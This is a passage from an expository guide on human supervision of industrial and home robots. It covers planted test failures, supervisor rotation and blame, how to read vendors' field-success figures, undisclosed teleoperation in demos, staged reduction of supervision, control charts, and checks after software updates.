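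Requiring two detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. If their errors were unrelated, false alarms in the second row would fall from 999 to about ten, and nearly nine in ten alarms would be real, but the pair would miss 19 failures instead of ten. Their errors will probably be related, though, especially if both use the same camera. Requiring agreement may be worthwhile for harmless failures. For harmful ones, the site should keep the more sensitive setting and make false alarms easier to check.

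### Comparing the remedies

*Planted test failures* are the only remedy that also measures whether supervision works. A colleague might turn a tote the wrong way round without warning and time how long the supervisor takes to react. Airport X-ray machines similarly add pictures of fictitious weapons to images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Revealing each test straight away and keeping it out of the robot's failure record can reduce this risk. The tests must also be harmless. In the cup experiment, for example, the robot corrected every planted error itself, whatever the participant had answered.

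The tests should cover the whole chain, from the detector to the supervisor's action. If the detector catches 90% of failures, and the supervisor responds in time to 95% of alarms and correctly in 95% of those cases, supervision prevents about 81% of the harm. That barely exceeds the 80% that the tote robot needed in the earlier damage example, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

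*Rotation* deals with tiredness and the half-hour limit on attention. Two technicians could take turns at a screen every 20 minutes, if each has useful work to do in between. This suits jobs that a newcomer can grasp at a glance better than complicated processes, because someone who needs 15 minutes to understand what is happening would spend most of her turn catching up. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. That is eight times as long as Bainbridge's half-hour, so Uber still needed the second operator and the camera.

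*Practice in direct control* maintains skills but does not improve attention. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or a simulator if that is impractical. Ten minutes a shift would give the technician far more practice than one real jam every ten shifts. She should also practise unfamiliar faults, since a real emergency may not match any written procedure.

*Displays that show intent*, for example by drawing the arm's next movement over the camera image, give the supervisor more time because she can object before the arm moves. The air traffic experiment suggests that a display should point out a possible problem and leave the decision to her. This takes more of her time, but the cup experiment suggests that quicker decisions aren't necessarily better. Bainbridge adds that automatic systems should fail obviously. A robot that keeps tightening its grip to compensate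 for a worn pad can hide the problem until the pad fails.

Giving the supervisor *authority to stop without penalty* costs almost nothing. An unnecessary stop takes about two minutes of a technician's time, or 67 cents, while a damaged tote costs $40. If stopping would prevent the damage, it saves money on average whenever the chance of damage is above about one in 60. A supervisor who follows this rule will usually stop the robot unnecessarily. If her manager holds those stops against her, she will learn to wait until she is sure, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

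For most robots, the best combination is probably an automatic stop for fast failures, alarms for slow ones, and regular practice and tests with planted failures for the people who answer the alarms. Continuous watching should be temporary, and people should do it in short turns.

### Whether supervisors are there to take the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who oversee automated systems can end up protecting the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. They have little control but are present when something goes wrong.

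The aftermath in Tempe fits this description in part. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Her lawyer said that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. But she also had to record events on the tablet, which had previously been a second person's job.

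The counterargument is that Vasquez did have control. She was free to look up, she knew the phone rule, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers disputed the details, saying she had been looking at work messages rather than the show. If supervisors were never held responsible, they would also have less reason to pay attention, and the people nearby would be less safe.

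Both arguments can be right, because Vasquez's responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. The charge is strongest when an employer assigns a task that hardly anyone could do, such as watching a reliable robot for eight hours and catching its one failure. Planted tests can help separate the supervisor's responsibility from the employer's. If alert, trained people in the same post catch only 60% of the test failures, the arrangement is at fault for the 40% they miss, and the employer knows this before anyone gets hurt. The employer can then state in writing that the supervisor is responsible for being at her post, staying off her phone and responding to alarms, and that the employer is responsible for the failures that people in that post usually miss.

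## Judging field records and reducing supervision

A robot in service soon produces more evidence than any trial. Records that suppliers publish about other sites provide some evidence even before the robot arrives. Both sources need checking, because an accurate success rate can still omit the help that people gave.

### Six questions about a success rate

- What counted as one job, and what counted as success?
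- How many jobs did the robot attempt, including the ones that failed?
- Who intervened, and does the rate count those jobs as failures?
- How varied was the work?
- Who measured the result?
- Did the software stay the same throughout?

The third question often matters most. If a robot needs a technician's help to deliver 30 of 1,000 totes, the supplier can truthfully report either that 100% of the totes arrived or that 97% arrived without help.

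Company records of robots at three factories leave many questions unanswered. AgiBot (2026) livestreamed its six-day run in June on Longcheer Technology's tablet line in Nanchang. Humanoid (2026), a British robot maker, describes a two-week trial of its wheeled robot at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. Figure describes its humanoid's work at BMW's Spartanburg plant.

| | AgiBot | Humanoid | Figure |
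|---|---|---|---|
| One job | An undefined "task" | One tote moved | Three metal parts loaded correctly |
| Number of jobs | 64,828 | Not published | About 30,000 |
| Success rate | 99.99% | Above 90% | Not published |
| Interventions | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Variety | One inspection area | Two tote sizes | One loading task |
| Who measured | AgiBot | Humanoid and Siemens | Figure |
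| Software fixed? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### What the three records establish

AgiBot's line produced 17,625 tablets during the livestream, so there were almost four "tasks" for each tablet. A success rate of 99.99% means about six tasks failed. If each failure spoiled a different tablet, about one tablet in 2,700 was spoiled, which is still a very good result for a humanoid.

This pair of figures is easy to confuse with a less impressive pair, 99.9% and 140 hours, from AgiBot's April 2026 announcement about the same factory. The success rate is "over 99%" on AgiBot's own page but "over 99.9%" in the version it sent to news agencies. At the 3,000 tablets per shift that AgiBot reports, "over 99%" allows up to 30 failures a shift, and "over 99.9%" allows up to three.

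The length of the June run is also unclear. Shanghai Municipal Government describes it as six days around the clock, which would be 144 hours. AgiBot gives "more than 64 hours" in its account of the livestream and approximately 100 in another release.

According to Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người AgiBot G2 "đứng dây chuyền" ráp loa* (2026), the robot puts each tablet into a test machine, waits for the result and sorts the tablet accordingly. Because the machine identifies the faulty tablets, the robot's 100% score for telling good tablets from faulty ones probably means only that it never put a tablet in the wrong place.

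The record is good evidence that AgiBot's robots can repeat short handling steps tens of thousands of times on a working line. But people worked beside them and AgiBot published no count of interventions, so the record doesn't show that the robots did this unaided.

Robots did less well at more varied work. Cotidianul's *Doi roboți au picat testul angajării în China* reports that AgiBot ran six robots of the same model in a Shanghai shop for 24 hours in November, and that two failed the developers' assessment. One came across an overfilled bin, left its route and then the shop, and never resumed cleaning. The other couldn't tell apart the products it had to restock. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, but 683 of them were interactions with customers. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many tasks the robots attempted.

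The Siemens trial is the closest match to the tote robot, because Humanoid's robot also moved 60 totes an hour. At that pace, a success rate just above 90% would allow up to six failures an hour, or 48 over eight hours. At the costs assumed earlier for a $10 robot, six failures an hour would cost $4 an hour, twice what the robot saves. The actual success rate may be much better, since "above 90%" is only a lower bound.

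Humanoid reports one success rate overall and another for autonomous work, which suggests that people helped with some totes. The eight hours are uptime, and the company claims only "more than 30 minutes" of continuous autonomous work. Siemens (2026) lists the throughput, uptime and autonomous success rate together, so a reader could easily mistake the eight hours for unaided work.

Even the 30 minutes may be partly luck. A robot that fails on one tote in ten gets through 30 totes without a failure about 4% of the time. Ten working days of eight hours contain 160 half-hours, so such a robot would complete about seven of them without a failure by chance. The trial shows that the robot can move totes at a useful pace in a real factory, but not that it would pay for itself or could work a shift with help only on request.

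Figure defined its measures best. A cycle succeeded only if all three parts were in place, and an intervention was any time a person had to pause or reset the robot. However, Figure published its targets, more than 99% success and no interventions per shift, without the results. AI Brief (2026) then reported the first target as a result, writing that accuracy "held above 99 percent". Figure mentions "every intervention logged", so there were probably some. At exactly 99% success, about 300 cycles would have failed, or one every four hours.

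BMW's own statement, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka), confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars but gives no accuracy or intervention figures. Figure's record is useful mainly for its 1,250 hours of running time, which showed that the forearm failed most often. BMW has since begun a project with the next model, which suggests that it saw some promise in the first.

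If a robot maker is publicly traded, buyers can also check its filings, where false statements carry legal penalties. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics' filing shows three robots at its flagship customer. Three robots can't have accumulated as much experience as a large fleet, though the count doesn't show how well they work.

### Remote operators, hidden and disclosed

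A demonstration in which a person steers the robot shows how its joints, hands and cameras perform, but not its learned controller. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that people controlled part of this remotely and that Elon Musk didn't mention the remote control on stage. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes a later Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected.

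1X openly markets remote operation of its home robot NEO as a feature for chores the robot hasn't learned. The owner schedules each session and approves the 1X employee's access by voice or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour during the session so that people in the room know the employee is controlling it.

The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in 2025, and SlashGear reports that the robot did not complete any task by itself. SMARTmania says that in an early press test, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, even with a person steering. It also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A controller trained on recordings of such human-steered work will probably not be much faster at first.

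As of 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called 1X's NEO "upcoming", with the first home deliveries promised for this year. 1X opened a factory in California in April and gave priority to its own employees. It expects to supply some American customers in 2026 and other countries from 2027. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* (2026) notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch.

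A coloured light shows a household who is steering NEO at that moment, but a buyer also needs to know how much of the work people do. 1X could publish the share of chores that NEO finishes each month without an employee's help. Buyers could then also check the company's promise that it will need these employees less and less.

To check whether people are steering a robot during a demonstration, it is better for a buyer to ask the supplier for the log of commands that reached the robot from outside than to have it disconnected from the network. A robot that stops when disconnected may only depend on remote computers, as NEO sometimes does when it works by itself. The contract should also state how much of the time people may steer the robot.

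### Starting strict and stepping down

The owner of the tote robot should start with supervision one level stricter than the tests suggest, because the robot will always meet conditions in service that the tests left out. The tests supported help on request, so a technician should watch the robot continuously at first. The robot might handle 160 totes a day for ten days, with the technician watching in short turns because attention fades. Watching all 1,600 totes would take about 27 hours and cost around $540 in wages.

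Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes a similar sequence for its humanoid AIR. The robot starts each job under an operator's direct control and learns from the recordings until it can do the task itself, "typically within a month". The operator then remains available for unfamiliar situations. The order is sensible, but elapsed time isn't evidence that the robot is ready. The company's 98% reliability figure isn't either, because it comes from a different machine, a two-armed cell that handled cables.

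The owner needs a log of every intervention and near miss, meaning an event that could easily have hurt someone or damaged something but didn't. Each entry should record:

- the time, the robot and the software version
- the kind of tote
- who or what noticed the problem first
- what the person did
- what would probably have happened otherwise

The log also needs the total number of totes of each kind, since 30 interventions can't be judged without it. Logging has to be quick, perhaps one button with the details added later, or people will leave out the small nudges. The owner can check for gaps by comparing the logged jams with the gate switch's record of openings.

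When deciding whether to stop watching the robot, the most important entry in the record is who noticed each failure first. Suppose the technician intervened 36 times in the 1,600 totes, which is just within the pass mark set earlier. The monitor detected 33 of the failures, and she alone spotted the other three. Once she stops watching, about one tote in 530 will fail without anyone knowing. The owner may accept this if those three totes were merely crooked, but if they had broken glass inside, the monitor needs another sensor before she stops watching.

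The supervisor can distort this evidence by stepping in too early. When a failure is harmless, she should give the monitor time to alert her before she acts. When a failure is harmful, she should act at once, and engineers can test the monitor separately by provoking similar failures.

The owner should write down the evidence for each step, and the trigger for reversing it, before the robot starts work. Otherwise the pressure to save wages may influence how people read the results. For the tote robot, the plan might be:

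| Step down | Evidence required | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| From continuous watching to help on request | At most 36 interventions in 1,600 totes, and a monitor that catches every harmful kind of failure | The failure rate rises, or the monitor misses a harmful failure |
| From one robot per technician to five | Twenty shifts within the limits, with short enough waits for help | Waits exceed the agreed maximum on two shifts |
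| From help on request to review afterwards, for empty totes at night | Twenty nights on which every stop could safely wait until morning | A stop creates a hazard or delays the morning shift |

Reducing supervision should require a planned decision, but anyone on shift should be able to restore the previous level immediately. If the robot injures or nearly injures someone, it should stop until engineers find the cause, however good its statistics are. After a repair, the count towards the next reduction in supervision starts again.

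### Why interventions may fall

If interventions drop from 3 per 100 totes to 1.5, the robot may have improved, the work may have become easier, or the supervisor may be missing more errors. A supervisor will notice a jam because the arm stops, but may miss a tote that arrives tilted or facing the wrong way.

Sampled inspection helps separate these explanations. Someone checks finished totes chosen at random, without knowing whether the log mentions them. Say that all failures involve totes with loose straps, which fail 20% of the time. The inspector might then find:

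| | Interventions per 100 totes | Missed failures per 100 totes | Failure rate for totes with loose straps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Better robot | 1.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Easier work | 1.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Less attentive supervisor | 1.5 | 2.0 | 20% |

A less attentive supervisor corrects fewer failures, but the robot fails as often as before, and the uncorrected failures reach the packers. Corrections also fall when the work gets easier because fewer totes have loose straps, but the robot still fails on the same share of those that do. If the owner reduces supervision because corrections have fallen, failures will increase with the next delivery of badly strapped totes.

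A small sample can reveal an inattentive supervisor. In 400 totes, the inspector should find about one missed failure if the supervisor is alert and about eight if she isn't. If five or more missed failures count as a warning, an inattentive supervisor will trigger it nine times in ten, and an alert one less than once in 200. Inspecting 400 totes takes 67 minutes at ten seconds per photograph.

Photographs of finished totes can't show the ones that fell behind the conveyor. The owner can detect those losses by comparing how many totes enter the cell with how many leave. The planted failures described in the previous section test the supervisor's attention more directly.

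### Detecting a failure rate that doubles

Some bad shifts are just bad luck, so the owner needs a rule for when to react. A control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, plots the number of failures in each shift between two limits. For $n$ totes a shift and a normal failure rate $p$, the limits are

$$np \pm 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The tote robot moves 480 totes in an eight-hour shift. If it normally needs help on 2% of them, the expected number of interventions is 9.6 per shift, and the chart's limits are 9.6 ± 9.2. The chart therefore signals at 19 or more interventions. If the robot has not changed, this happens by chance about once in 230 shifts.

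If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the expected number rises to 19.2, just above the limit. The chart then has a 55% chance of signalling in any one shift, so it takes about two shifts on average to signal. If the rate rises only to 3%, it takes about seven. A cumulative chart, which adds up the excess over several shifts, usually finds small lasting increases sooner.

Because the lower limit is 0.4, a shift without any interventions is also a signal. A robot with a 2% failure rate would have such a shift only about once in 16,000 shifts. The owner should find out whether the robot has improved, the totes have changed or someone has stopped filling in the log.

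These limits assume that failures are independent. If failures come in clumps, the chart will give too many false alarms, so the owner should set the limits from the spread observed over the first 20 or more shifts.

Rare failures are much harder to track. If the robot damages one tote in 5,000, the owner can expect five damaged totes in 25,000, which takes one robot 52 shifts. On a chart with one point for every 25,000 totes, a point signals a problem when it reaches 12 damaged totes. If the damage rate doubles, each point has only a 30% chance of reaching 12, so a signal takes about 170 shifts on average. Pooling the records of 20 robots with the same software would cut that to fewer than nine shifts. The owner should also investigate each damaged tote without waiting for the chart to signal a problem.

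### After a software update

After a robot is retrained, its old failure rates no longer measure its current performance, but some evidence remains valid. The human baseline still holds, as do tests of the gate switch, the fence and the brakes if nobody has changed those parts. The log is still useful for choosing totes for the first tests of the new version. The monitor needs checking again if it relies on the controller's internal signals, because the old alarm threshold may no longer fit.

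Statisticians sometimes keep old data but give it less weight. With $x$ failures in $n$ totes and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{w\,x_{\text{old}} + x_{\text{new}}}{w\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the old version failed on 400 of 20,000 totes, or 2%, and the new one fails on 15 of its first 500, or 3%. If the old data gets full weight, the new version's estimated failure rate is 2.02%, which almost hides the possible deterioration. With a weight of 0.05 the estimate is 2.33%, and with no weight it is 3%. Nobody can know the right weight in advance, so zero is the safe choice when deciding whether to reduce supervision.

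Even less of a field record carries over to a new task or a new robot. AgiBot's robots began fitting speakers at Longcheer in November, and Kiến Thức points out that the 99.99% figure comes from the earlier inspection work. At BMW, the Figure 03 robot sorts parts into a trolley, whereas the earlier robot loaded sheet metal. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration and gives no performance figures. The 90,000 parts the earlier robot loaded are little help in predicting how often the new one will fail.

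The purchase contract should forbid updates without notice and let the owner return to the previous version. When an update arrives, engineers run it on a fixed set of difficult totes, including every kind that has caused trouble before. They then release it to a few robots, under supervision one level stricter than usual.

Suppose the owner has 20 robots and updates the software on two. The other 18 keep the old version for comparison, so the two groups should handle the same mix of totes. If interventions rise on all 20, the new software probably isn't the cause.

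The two updated robots move 960 totes in a shift and would normally need help with about 19. If the update has doubled the failure rate, they will need help with about 38, and a control chart for the pair has an 83% chance of signalling in the first shift. By the end of that shift, the update will have caused about 19 extra failures. If all 20 robots had been updated, it would have caused 192, or more than six hours of extra work for the technicians.

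A short first stage won't reveal a rise in rare damage. After five shifts without damage, the pair will have moved 4,800 totes, which rules out only a damage rate above about one in 1,600. To confirm that the new version stays within the limit of one in 5,000, it has to move almost 15,000 totes without damaging any, which would take the pair about 16 shifts. If the owner updates the other 18 robots after the first five shifts, the whole fleet can move the remaining 10,000 or so totes in just over one shift, but an undetected fault would then affect all 20 robots.
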